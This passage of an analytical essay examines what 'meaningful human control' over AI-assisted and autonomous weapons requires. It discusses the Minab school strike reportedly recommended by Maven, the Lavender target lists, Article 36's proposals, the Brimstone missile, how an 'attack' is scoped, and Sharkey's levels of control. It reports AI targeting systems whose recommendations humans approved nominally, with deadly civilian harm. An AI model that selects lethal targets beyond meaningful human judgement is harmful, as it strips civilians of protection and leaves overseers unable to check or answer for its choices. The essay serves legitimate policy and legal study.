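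Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about one every four minutes, day and night. That pace is a reason to ask how long anyone spent on each approval, though it can't settle the question, since many teams work at once and planners may have studied some of the targets for years. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Former officials similarly told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems had largely worked as programmed but the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

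On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The New York Times reported that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) summarises that report as saying that old intelligence still showed the school as part of the military base next door, although a fence had gone up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

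Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. Its sources were officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who also blamed outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

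Petraeus may well be right, but that would not settle whether the approval was nominal. The officer might have studied the site carefully and been misled by a map ten years out of date, or might have accepted Maven's recommendation without looking. Telling which happened would require knowing what the officer saw, how long the review took, and whether anyone could have requested recent imagery, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The American military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September 2026, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Hudson observes that no rule requires the military to pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly for a strike that causes grave civilian harm.

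If Bloomberg's sources are correct, though, investigators still asked about the intelligence, the staffing and the software despite the human decision, and officials did not blame a lone operator. Minab therefore counts somewhat against the fourth step of the argument. Blaming the software is also risky, because commanders can use a machine to avoid responsibility just as they can use a human approver. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant argues that AI gives armed forces "a rationale to be more violent". The people who set the pace and cut the staff made their choices before any software proposed the school as a target.

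### The case for keeping a weak approver

Defenders of a human in the loop can reply that even a weak approver is better than none, because someone remains answerable and someone can still stop a strike. The Lavender testimony partly supports them. B.'s check was poor, but it would have spared a woman whom the software had marked. The officers could also describe the system to journalists because they had worked inside it, and full automation would have left fewer such witnesses.

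Critics reply that the approver may be accountable in name only. *Meaningful human command (2023)* lists three usual conditions for moral responsibility: control over one's own decisions, knowledge of the circumstances, and the ability to act on one's intentions. A nominal approver may lack any of them. Punishing her for an error she could not have detected would be unfair, but if a court acquits her, there may be no other defendant. Human Rights Watch argued in a 2016 memorandum, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, that an operator without meaningful control would escape liability. It was referring to weapons that act independently. A prosecutor would find it easier to charge someone who authorised the strike, although her signature alone wouldn't prove that she knew the target was unlawful.

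The memorandum proposed requiring meaningful control by law, so that a commander who used any weapon without it could be criminally liable even if no unlawful strike followed. A prosecutor would then not have to prove that Captain Lewis was careless before charging the colonel who ordered 300 approvals a night.

B. could not have stopped a strike on a militant's brother by listening for a man's voice. The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for gross errors that anyone would notice, and weak for the errors the software makes most often.

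Whether nominal approval is worse than none depends on what the government would do without the approver. If it would have to suspend the strikes or justify its software, her presence does harm by letting it avoid doing either. If it would carry on regardless, removing her gains nothing, and the few errors she catches would go uncaught. On the officers' account, the Israeli army wanted targets so urgently in late 2023 that it might well have carried on. An armed force can also keep a 20-second check for the mistakes it catches, provided it still has to justify the software, the threshold and the workload as if no human had approved the strikes.

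## What Article 36 asked for between 2013 and 2016

Article 36 developed its demand in response to a promise by the British government. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. He said that a few naval defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but that naval personnel would always help set their parameters. Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Royal Navy, pressed him about systems that react to incoming missiles and torpedoes. Lord Astor compared an automatic system to a car's automatic gearbox, which responds the same way each time. He then promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control", according to *Armed Forces* (2013), Hansard's official record of the debate.

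The minister's account meant that a ship's gun that fires by itself could be under human control if a sailor had helped set it up. The Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt repeated the pledge in the Commons in June, according to Hansard's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013).

### The pledge and the doctrine note

Article 36 replied in April 2013 with *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy. It welcomed the pledge but compared it with the Ministry of Defence's *JDN 2/11* (2011), a Joint Doctrine Note on unmanned aircraft. The note describes a hypothetical drone that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. It says that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, without recourse to a human. According to the note, this would be "entirely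 legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war and satisfied the rules of engagement, which are a force's own instructions on when it may fire.

The note did not strictly contradict Lord Astor's pledge. It described what the law might allow, and a government can promise not to do something lawful. Its drafters also expected machines to have particular trouble with distinction and proportionality, and recorded that the ministry had no current intention of removing people from the chain of command over weapons.

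Article 36 objected that nobody could tell what the pledge excluded. It observed that in every situation anyone envisaged, a human would set at least some parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission. If setting some parameters counts as human control, the pledge permits every such weapon; otherwise, the government still had to explain what does count. Article 36 warned that without an explanation, British policy risked being "so ambiguous as to be meaningless".

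The meaning of "autonomous" was just as uncertain. Marsh (2014), in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, a policy brief for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, noted that the ministry reserved the word for systems with a human level of situational understanding. A machine could find, select and strike targets by itself and still not qualify. Under this definition, Lord Astor could deny that Britain had fully autonomous weapons. Yet a Royal Air Force (RAF) publication had described its own Brimstone, an anti-tank missile already in service, as "fully autonomous".

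Article 36 also disputed the drafters' suggestion that a machine might one day "solve" proportionality, arguing that weighing civilian harm requires a moral judgement. It added that choosing to comply with the law has value only if the person could have chosen otherwise, and that nobody would want to deploy a machine free to commit war crimes. This argument explains why a programmed restraint differs from obedience to law, but it is less persuasive as a reason to prefer the soldier, since the people living beside the target gain nothing from the soldier's freedom to break the law.

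### Information, action and accountability

The April 2013 paper asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set out three minimum requirements:

- Information: the operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
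- Action: a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

Requiring a positive action rules out approval by silence. If a weapon strikes unless its supervisor objects, a supervisor who misses the warning has done nothing that could count as starting the attack. But the person who presses the fire button every time the light comes on does take a positive action, so this requirement alone allows the arrangement that Article 36 criticised seven months later.

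An operator who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on would fail the information requirement, because she learns nothing from the light about the target area or the weapon's effects. An operator who can see a vehicle clearly but doesn't know why the software chose it would also fail. So would the Israeli officers who said they adopted Lavender's lists without asking why the program had marked someone, however long they spent on each name. But Article 36 did not ask that operators understand how the weapon works or specify how long they should have to study the information, so an army that showed them all the right facts for only eight seconds might claim to have complied.

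The accountability requirement addresses approvers who have no reason to care whether their decision is right. An analyst may pass on whatever the software proposes if only the officer at the end of the chain will be held accountable. Article 36 included the people who assess the information as well as those who carry out the attack, so the analyst would be accountable too. The threat of an inquiry may make people check more carefully, but it cannot give them time or evidence. Captain Lewis, the officer with eight seconds for each target, took a positive action and was accountable for it, so whether the 2013 requirements exclude her approval depends almost entirely on what counts as "adequate" information.

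### Questions for governments

In its November 2013 memorandum, Article 36 replaced the list with questions for the diplomats who were about to take up the subject. It asked what meaningful human control over an attack consists of and when control stops being meaningful. It also asked states to explain in detail how they controlled the weapons they already had, and said the British pledge needed such an explanation. Article 36 reasoned that a government that could not explain its control over a missile it already had would have little basis for assurances about future weapons.

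The memorandum also put more emphasis on the limits a commander sets before launch: the target profile, the search area and the search duration. A person can exercise judgement by setting these limits, without approving each target as it appears. This makes the demand more flexible than a rule that somebody must press a button for every strike, but also makes compliance harder to check.

Article 36 revised the memorandum in May 2014 to say that those who plan or decide on an attack should know enough to predict how the weapon will behave and what effects it will have. It asked governments to accept, before they worked out the details, that human control must be "meaningful not formulaic" and must apply to individual attacks. It also changed its November question about how far programming could "operate as a form of" human control, asking instead how far programming could "augment or enable"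 such control. The new wording treats software as an aid to human control and no longer as a possible form of it.

Laura Boillot presented the demand at that month's meeting in Geneva. *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (Boillot, 2014) called for a treaty that would oblige states to keep meaningful human control over individual attacks and would thereby prohibit weapons that operated without it. Diplomats would have to describe the required control rather than the prohibited weapons, which is useful when nobody has built those weapons yet.

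The British government gave a fuller answer that November, when Lord West asked about its policy again. Lord Astor called meaningful human control "an emergent concept" that Britain was working to define, according to Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*. He said that in British operations a human assessed every target and authorised every weapons release. In a few defensive systems, such as the Phalanx gun, a machine acquired the target, but a human still had to authorise the release.

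This answer went further than the pledge, because assessing a target involves more than pressing a button. But the Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that Phalanx and a similar system in Afghanistan had to counter incoming fire too quickly for a human to initiate the response. Presumably, a person authorises such a gun to fire by switching it to automatic beforehand. "Authorised by a human" can therefore mean that someone approved a particular target, or a period during which the gun selects its own targets.

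### The four elements of 2016

In April 2016 Article 36 supported its two premises about machine force and the fire button with a fuller account of what control requires. Richard Moyes's background paper named four elements:

1. Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon responds in expected ways, rarely fails, does no unwanted harm when it does fail, and works in a way that its practical users can understand.
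2. Accurate information. The user knows the outcome sought, including the consequences to avoid, as well as the technology and the place where it will operate.
3. Timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention. A person decides to activate the weapon while the information is still current, and may need to be able to stop it if it operates for long.
4. Accountability to a certain standard, which covers the commander and the wider system that produces the weapon and the information.

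These elements close several gaps in the 2013 list. Article 36 replaced "positive action" with "judgement and action", so pressing a button whenever a light comes on no longer meets any part of the standard. The transparency requirement rules out an operator who does not know what the software's red outline means. The timeliness requirement rules out approvals based on information that was good on Monday but out of date by Thursday. Accountability now extends to the colonel who set Captain Lewis's pace.

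Article 36 did not make the authority to refuse a separate element, but it did write that a person must be able to act on a legal judgement in time, which excludes an operator whose refusals have no effect. The elements do less to exclude an officer who has the facts, the time and the authority but defers to the machine anyway, as many participants in Holbrook's drone experiments did. Most of the elements describe conditions that make judgement possible, and the one that names judgement itself includes no way to check whether anyone has exercised it.

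Article 36 also wrote that a weapon must meet a test of "sufficiency" in each of the four areas before the overall control is sufficient. If a commander knows nothing about the village a missile is flying towards, control is therefore insufficient, however reliable the missile is.

### Before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes used the same elements in their paper for the April 2016 meeting, but asked at what stages of a weapon's life people exercise control. They began with design, purchase and training, long before any attack. They compared weapons engineers with the biologists who halted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s because they feared its consequences. But engineers who want to preserve human control have no agreed form of it to build in. They also wanted weapons to come with guidance and limits on where armed forces may use them.

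During hostilities, a commander weighs what she expects the weapon to do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted harm. Roff and Moyes did not accept earlier work as a substitute for this judgement. Good testing and a general order from headquarters help the commander, but a government cannot cite either as proof that somebody controlled the attack.

Afterwards, armed forces and courts establish who was responsible. Roff and Moyes argued that treating the weapon as a tool makes this easier, because the law on commanders already depends on effective control and could be refined where it falls short. They also cited Roff's comparison of advanced autonomous weapons with the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. A handler who trains an animal badly may be guilty of neglecting a duty even though the animal made the fatal mistake. The expectation of such consequences should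 also affect how people design, buy and use weapons.

This account fits poorly with one detail in Roff and Moyes, who allowed "another system, process, or human" to make the timely intervention and said that "timely" might mean picoseconds. No person judges anything in a picosecond, so an automatic cut-off that fast cannot supply the judgement that an approver has failed to exercise. It may still save lives by enforcing a limit that a person chose earlier.

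### The elements applied to Brimstone

In 2014, Article 36 used as an example Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that entered service in 2005 and that the RAF called fully autonomous. In its original radar mode, the missile searches for vehicles and compares the radar returns with a target signature in its memory. If it finds no match, it destroys itself. A briefing for the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists launch settings that include the target's position, the points where the search starts and stops, and the attack mode. The crew can confine the search to a box on the map, but in this mode the missile selects which vehicle in the box to hit.

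How the RAF could use its Brimstone missiles depended on the setting. According to Marsh, RAF aircraft fired 24 radar-guided Brimstones at a convoy in Libya in September 2011 and destroyed seven or eight vehicles. The American think tank CSIS places the strike at Sebha and says there were no reports of collateral damage. In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a person to monitor the attack until impact, so the RAF could not use the original missile as its designers had intended. The ministry ordered an additional laser seeker so that an operator could direct the missile to a chosen target, and the modified version entered service in 2008.

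On the technology element, Brimstone fairly clearly fails safely, because it destroys itself if it finds no target. Its predictability depends on which vehicles the enemy drives. The RAF said that Brimstone rejects cars and buses, while Defense Media Network reported that a school bus full of children has much the same microwave signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. Both can be true, because a missile set to find tanks can ignore both vehicles, but one set to find pickups might well strike the bus.

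The information element is clear to apply in extreme cases. Suppose a crew has watched an armoured column on an empty desert road and drawn the box tightly around it. The crew does not know which missile will hit which vehicle, but this hardly matters if every vehicle is a lawful target. A crew that draws the same box because a light came on fails the test, even though the missile and target are the same.

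On timing, the crew has to make a positive decision to fire, and its information has little time to go out of date. CSIS gives the early versions a range of up to 20 kilometres, which takes about a minute at the speed of sound, and the missile flies faster than that. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could still drive a kilometre into the box in that minute. Article 36 wrote only that a weapon operating "over a longer period of time" may need some capacity for intervention, and it did not say whether a minute is long. The British rules in Afghanistan were stricter. The manufacturer MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) still lists a fire-and-forget mode alongside two that use the laser, so the level of control depends partly on which mode the crew selects. Approval can be nominal even with the laser, because an operator can keep it pointed at whatever the software proposed without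 asking what the object is.

The 2011 British doctrine note placed legal responsibility on the last person to issue the command authorising an activity. Article 36 would have extended it to the people who programmed the target signature and supplied the intelligence, but did not say how to divide it among them.

Most of the remaining difficulty is a matter of degree. Suppose the crew expands its search box from one kilometre on each side to ten, making the area a hundred times larger. The crew may have seen every vehicle in the small box, but it cannot have seen every vehicle in the large one. At some size in between, the crew is no longer judging particular vehicles when it gives its approval, but guessing what traffic the box contains. In 2016 Article 36 described a similar case, in which a group of fighting vehicles spreads over an ever wider area, and accepted that neither existing law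 nor its own four elements immediately settle where the limit lies.

A year earlier, Article 36 had offered a way to rank some of these cases, in statements collected as *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015). A user has less control over a weapon's effects if the weapon operates for longer, covers a wider area, uses broader target indicators, or enters a place where more people and objects match those indicators. An attack that is worse than another in all four respects is clearly less controlled. If it covers a larger area but with less traffic, this method may not show which attack is less controlled. Article 36 accepted that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small area of land.

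### A structure for debate

Article 36 left these questions open deliberately. It told the 2015 meeting that it saw meaningful human control as "a way of structuring debate", and wrote in 2016 that it had never presented the phrase as the debate's conclusion. It proposed that the CCW define lethal autonomous weapons as systems with elements of autonomy that operate "without the necessary forms of human control". Under that definition, nobody could judge whether a radar-guided Brimstone was acceptable until states had agreed how large an area the missile could search and how much its users had to know about that area.

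Article 36 said in 2015 that it "certainly" did not see the phrase "meaningful human control" as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons, and that it expected the discussion to lead to a prohibition. A government could reasonably hesitate to accept a legal duty before its content was settled, especially when the group proposing it already expected a prohibition. Article 36 answered that states that found the phrase too vague should hold focused talks on its meaning.

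By April 2016, Britain had still not explained what would count as human control, according to Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Moyes (2020), in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, later found useful detail on human control scattered through British statements to the CCW, although the government still maintained that no new law was needed.

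## Why the demand covers each individual attack

Article 36's full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Without the last three words, a careful officer could satisfy the demand and still approve most of her strikes blindly. Suppose a commander studies a valley for an hour, concludes that the vehicles in it are enemy tanks, and activates a weapon that will search there for tanks. If it strikes within minutes, the weapon hits a vehicle she has judged, and her approval of that strike is real. If it is still searching the next morning, it may hit a vehicle that was thirty kilometres away when she gave her approval. Her approval of that strike is nominal, because she knew nothing about the vehicle and would have approved whether it was a tank or a tractor.

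Article 36 said in its 2014 memorandum that it chose to focus on individual attacks because the rules of IHL already apply at that level. It also told diplomats they would need to discuss where an individual attack begins and ends.

### What the law means by an attack

Under Additional Protocol I, any act of violence against the enemy is an attack, even if its purpose is defensive. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia repeated this definition in its 2005 judgment on General Pavle Strugar, which the Case Matrix Network excerpts. Drawing on the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, the tribunal added that an attack is a combat action, meaning the use of armed force to carry out a military operation. Neither definition sets the size of an attack, so a single shell counts as one and, on a loose reading, so does a week of bombardment.

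The size of an attack matters because a commander must make the main legal judgements once per attack. Suppose she expects a weapon to make ten strikes in an afternoon. Nine will destroy rocket launchers in open fields and harm nobody. The tenth will destroy an empty supply lorry and kill six people in the house beside it. If each strike is an attack, she would probably have to refuse the tenth as disproportionate. If all ten are one attack, she can weigh the six deaths against nine launchers and a lorry, and the total may look acceptable.

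### The argument of 2016

In its April 2016 background paper, Article 36 began with the people to whom the law applies, those who plan or decide on an attack. They must direct it at a specific military objective. Whether an object is a military objective depends on the advantage that destroying it offers at the time, so nobody can decide this once for all objects of the same type. Article 36 concluded that a machine must not go from one attack to the next until a person has judged the next one and can act on that judgement.

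It then granted that one attack may include several strikes. A commander who orders fire on a column of twelve tanks makes one decision, because she can judge the column as a whole when it is in one place at one time. But an attack needs some limit in space, time or purpose. Otherwise commanders could make their legal judgements about a whole campaign, which may look lawful overall even if some of its strikes are unlawful.

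Autonomous weapons give armed forces a reason to loosen the limit on what counts as one attack. If a weapon can search for a day, interrupting it before each attack wastes much of its usefulness. A commander can avoid this by describing the whole day as one attack. Article 36 feared that this description would become normal. One human judgement would then cover more events, and the person making it would know less about each. Estimates of the risk to civilians would also get worse, because that risk is easier to estimate for a small area and a short period.

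Article 36 thought this would also undermine the national weapons reviews that some governments considered a sufficient safeguard. A new weapon will pass its review more easily if it has itself led people to accept a broader idea of an attack.

The legal part of this argument is stronger than the prediction. A government could reply that "every tank in this valley today" is specific enough to count as an objective, but it would struggle to say the same of every tank in a province this month. The prediction concerns incentives, and Article 36 cited no state that had already broadened what it counted as a single attack. Later evidence is mixed. According to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always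 under a supervisor who can intervene. But the ICRC also sees armed forces becoming interested in using them against more types of target and in more situations.

### What a commander approves with a sensor-fused shell

Article 36's main example was the sensor-fused weapon, which was already in service. With artillery shells of this type, such as the SMArt 155 and the BONUS, the commander chooses where the shell will search, and the weapon shoots a metal projectile at the first object that matches its target profile. If it finds no match, it neutralises itself. After firing, the commander cannot control which vehicle it hits.

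Some civilian vehicles may also match the profile. Article 36 complained in 2014 that neither the manufacturers of such weapons nor the governments that owned them had published which civilian objects the weapons might strike, or what tests anyone had done to find out.

The commander therefore approves an area, and approves a vehicle as a target only indirectly. Her approval can still be real. If a drone shows her three tanks and nothing else there just before she fires, the shell will hit a tank or nothing. If she had seen a school bus, she would have waited or moved the search area. Article 36 accepted this reasoning in 2013 for small, fixed areas and short searches, because a commander can then be expected to know what else the weapon might hit. The reasoning fails once the area contains things she doesn't know about.

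States have already limited how much a single release of one kind of weapon may do. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs. The ICRC explains that a weapon can be exempt if it contains fewer than ten of these bombs, and each is designed to find and strike a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself. This limits how many objects one release can hit, but not how large an area the bombs may search or for how long.

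### A larger area and a longer search

Consider two invented searches for tanks. In both, a commander studies the area for one hour and then gives a single approval.

| | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 2 km | 20 km |
| Area | about 12.6 km² | about 1,257 km² (100 times as large) |
| Duration | 10 minutes | 24 hours (144 times as long) |
| Study time per square kilometre | almost 5 minutes | about 3 seconds |
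| Tractors the sensor would take for tanks | about 0.02 | about 300 |

The last row assumes that, in every 100 square kilometres, one tractor that the sensor would mistake for a tank starts its engine each hour. The expected number of these tractors is proportional to area multiplied by time, so it is 14,400 times higher in the large search than in the small one. In the small search, there is about a one in fifty chance that any such tractor will appear. In the large search, the expected number is 300, and each is an opportunity for a mistake. A weapon with four missiles can strike at most four objects, but the commander cannot know which four. Real traffic is less even, with far fewer tractors in a desert and more at harvest time.

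A larger search area leaves a commander less time to examine each part of it, and a longer search makes her information out of date, however closely she looked. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. If the commander approves a strike on it at dawn, it may no longer be a military objective by noon.

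The type of target matters as well as the area and time. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because their status changes less and civilians own few things that resemble them. A day's search for a submarine across 20 kilometres of sea might therefore leave less to chance than a ten-minute search for pickup trucks in a town. The draft international rules also include limits on area, duration and the number of strikes.

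### Where one attack ends

The law does not specify whether the large search is one attack or many. Jonathan Kwik's *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) explains that autonomous weapons are unlawful altogether if every shot is an attack that needs its own human judgement, but that the law permits a great deal of autonomous activity if each activation counts as one attack.

To illustrate the problem, the Asser Institute (2024), the research centre where Kwik works, describes a commander who uses an autonomous weapon twice in a day. At noon it fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks. At three o'clock it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main roads. That makes thirteen attacks if one counts shots, eight by targets and two by activations. Kwik groups strikes by how close they are in time and space, and counts five. Presumably the platoon's tanks were close enough together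 to count as one attack, while the tanks on the separate roads count as one each. His method fits the way commanders think about a column or a platoon, but someone still has to decide how close strikes must be to count as one attack.

The ICRC counts an attack each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, even if it fires several shots at once. It holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a human can make the legal judgement. The CCW's rules on landmines offer a precedent, since several of them apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. On the ICRC's view, Kwik's commander launched eight attacks, four beginning at noon and four at three.

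A commander could not then reduce the number of judgements she must make by calling a long search one attack. But she could make them all at once, about objects she has never seen. The ICRC accepts this only if she can anticipate every possible strike, over the whole area and period, and be sure that each would be lawful. In the large search, she could not rule out a strike on any of some 300 tractors, so she would not be permitted to activate the weapon. The ICRC reaches much the same practical result as Article 36 without specifying how large a single attack may be.

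In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual object the weapon will strike, so nobody can complete it before someone or something has identified that object. A judgement of proportionality must also wait, because it presupposes a verified target. He concludes that a commander cannot finish her legal work when she activates the weapon. Campaigners could use this argument to insist that a person stay involved after activation, while a government could use it to argue that the machine must do part of the verifying.

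States disagreed about what counts as a single attack before autonomous weapons made the question urgent. The ICRC lists ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, that assess military advantage from the attack "as a whole" rather than from its separate parts, and the American military's law of war manual takes a similar approach. The ICRC replies that even an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and that strikes count together only if they are suitably related, as when several weapons destroy radars in one assault on an air-defence system. By that standard, the military advantage of destroying the nine launchers could justify the strike on the supply lorry only if all ten strikes belonged to one such assault.

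The law does not define where an attack ends, and Article 36 treated this gap as a reason for states to agree on an answer. That is a fair case for a new rule, but until states adopt one, a government can promise control over every individual attack and decide for itself how many attacks there were.

### The people who decide before the last approver

Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher at VU University Amsterdam, argued that the debate paid too much attention to the person who releases the weapon. Her paper *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, and on courses and exercises she attended. She found that many people share control over a strike, and that most of them do their work long before it happens.

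NATO's targeting process has six phases. Before it starts, the alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The commander then turns the political aims into military tasks. Staff analyse, check and nominate particular targets, and the commander, with legal and political advisers present, decides which of them go on a prioritised list. Planners choose suitable weapons and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander assigns the targets to units, which plan and carry out the missions in the fifth phase, the first in which anyone releases a weapon. Analysts then assess the results. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work.

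The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post by Ekelhof, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot has a description of the compound, its coordinates and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, but will probably never see it. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law. Ekelhof quotes Article 36's premise about the fire button and notes that one could argue either way about this pilot. She thinks it is more useful to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the important decisions.

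This is a good answer for the compound, because other people have examined that particular target and a commander has approved it. Her account is less reassuring about strikes on targets that appear at short notice, where the pilot may receive as little information as possible and may not know the type of target. It also mainly describes how Western forces are supposed to work, and cannot show how carefully a given staff checks its targets in a given war.

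On the whole, Ekelhof's account confirms the worry about stretched attacks. The process she describes gradually narrows a broad set of targets to one compound at known coordinates. With an autonomous weapon, the people involved may stop at "tanks within 20 kilometres" and let a sensor select the target. Sharing control among many officers and lawyers does not help if they all approve only that description, because none of them has judged the vehicle that the weapon eventually strikes.

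Ekelhof's findings also suggest why a commander might prefer to approve a category of targets and let the weapons find its members. Analysing an enemy's networks to find targets can take many months, and staff must keep checking the results. Insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre, for example, but a week later they may have left and local people may have moved back in. Ekelhof reports that NATO members learned in the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State that a force can easily run out of prepared targets within days or weeks.

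She is right, however, that rules about the moment of activation would miss a lot. Software that chooses which images an analyst sees, or labels someone a combatant, can influence a target list before anyone has considered a weapon. These choices limit what people can decide later in the process, and Ekelhof warns that this could lead to a lack of accountability. Additional Protocol I requires precautions from those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, not just from the last approver. An officer who plans the strike on the compound must also do what is feasible to verify the target, and is much better placed to do so than a pilot above the clouds.

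## Tests of real approval proposed by other advocates and scholars

Several people who agreed with Article 36 that pressing a fire button is not control had their own ideas about what is. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began with how much of the decision a computer has already made when a person first sees the target. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, divides the possibilities into five levels:

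1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets, and a person chooses which of them to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it with no human involvement.

A government can truthfully promise a human in the loop at any of Sharkey's first three levels. Level 4 puts the human on the loop, and level 5 describes an autonomous weapon. Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal and would accept level 2 if the person really deliberates about the proposed targets. He rejects level 3, even though it has a human in the loop, as well as levels 4 and 5.

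### Why Sharkey distrusts level 3

He bases his objection on psychology. People use fast, automatic reasoning to ride a bicycle or play tennis, and slow, deliberate reasoning to make a diplomatic decision. Deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and a person has to override it to deliberate.

According to Sharkey, people who reason automatically suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, favour whatever someone has just suggested, and ignore missing evidence. An officer who glimpses people loading muckrakes onto a lorry may conclude that they are loading rifles. A man firing a rifle may look hostile until someone notices the wolf hunting his goats. If a computer has already marked the man as a target, the officer is even less likely to look for another explanation.

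At level 3, the computer supplies an answer and the person only has to accept it. Sharkey argues that this produces automation bias, and he cites an experiment in which people supervising Tomahawk missiles became less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. Level 4 also undermines the legal presumption that a doubtful target is civilian, because the attack goes ahead if an unsure operator does nothing.

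Sharkey's position on level 3 has changed over time. In February 2014, Sharkey and Brehm called it unacceptable in *Losing control of our humanity*. A month later he told an expert meeting that it could be acceptable with adequate time for deliberation, according to his summary in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014). By 2018 he was rejecting it outright again.

If the problem with level 3 is haste, an army can fix it by giving each approver twenty minutes, but an approver who starts from somebody else's answer may spend that time finding reasons to agree with it. Sharkey's reason in 2018 is closer to this second problem, since he says that operators at this level disregard contradictory information or never look for it.

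That diagnosis also casts doubt on level 2. Sharkey concedes that people may simply accept the top entry on a ranked list. If an army let Captain Lewis, the officer with eight seconds per target, choose among three proposals at a time, she would move up to level 2 without exercising any more judgement. Yet an officer who spends an hour on each proposal and sends back the bad ones would remain at level 3. The levels are a good guide to where nominal approval is likely, but they classify the arrangement, not what the person does within it.

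### Awareness, participation and a means to stop

Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and is separate from the ICRC. In May 2014 ICRAC gave diplomats three minimum standards, which Horowitz and Scharre quote:

- The commander or operator has full awareness of the target area and its context, and can perceive and react to any change since the planning of the attack.
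- She takes an active cognitive part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the target, the need to attack it and the likely accidental harm.
- She has a means to suspend or abort the attack rapidly.

The person at the fire button fails the first two standards, and Captain Lewis fails for lack of time. An officer who carefully studies a site on imagery ten years out of date also fails, because she lacks full awareness of the area. Yet her approval is not nominal, since she would have refused if the images had shown a school. ICRAC's standards therefore exclude some honest judgements based on poor information, as well as approvals that involve no judgement.

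The standards do not separately require the operator to understand the software. An operator who can see for herself that a vehicle is a tractor doesn't need to know that the software looks for hot engines, so this gap is smaller than it seems. But she depends more on knowing how the software works when she can see less.

Cognitive participation is the condition most relevant to an officer who has the facts and the time but still defers to the machine. ICRAC did not explain how an inspector would recognise it. Instead, in a statement Sharkey delivered in November 2014, ICRAC (2014) put the burden of explanation on governments. It told states that if they promised a human in the loop, "we want to know exactly what that means", and asked whether they were sure there would be a chance to deliberate.

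### Heyns and Human Rights Watch

Heyns approached the question through human rights law, which protects each person's life separately. In 2014 he said he hoped to set out elements of meaningful human control in his next report to the UN General Assembly, according to ICLA's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*, a page from his institute in Pretoria. He was also worried about police use of these weapons. His report that year (United Nations, 2014) drops "lethal" from the weapons' name because the word would exclude less lethal ones that police might use.

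In a later article, Heyns (2017) argues that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force. Heyns writes that a person launching a traditional weapon decided when to use force and against whom. If control has to cover both decisions, the person at the fire button does not have it, because the light determines when to fire and at whom. The Israeli officer B., who checked only that the target Lavender had marked was a man, hardly decided against whom to use force either.

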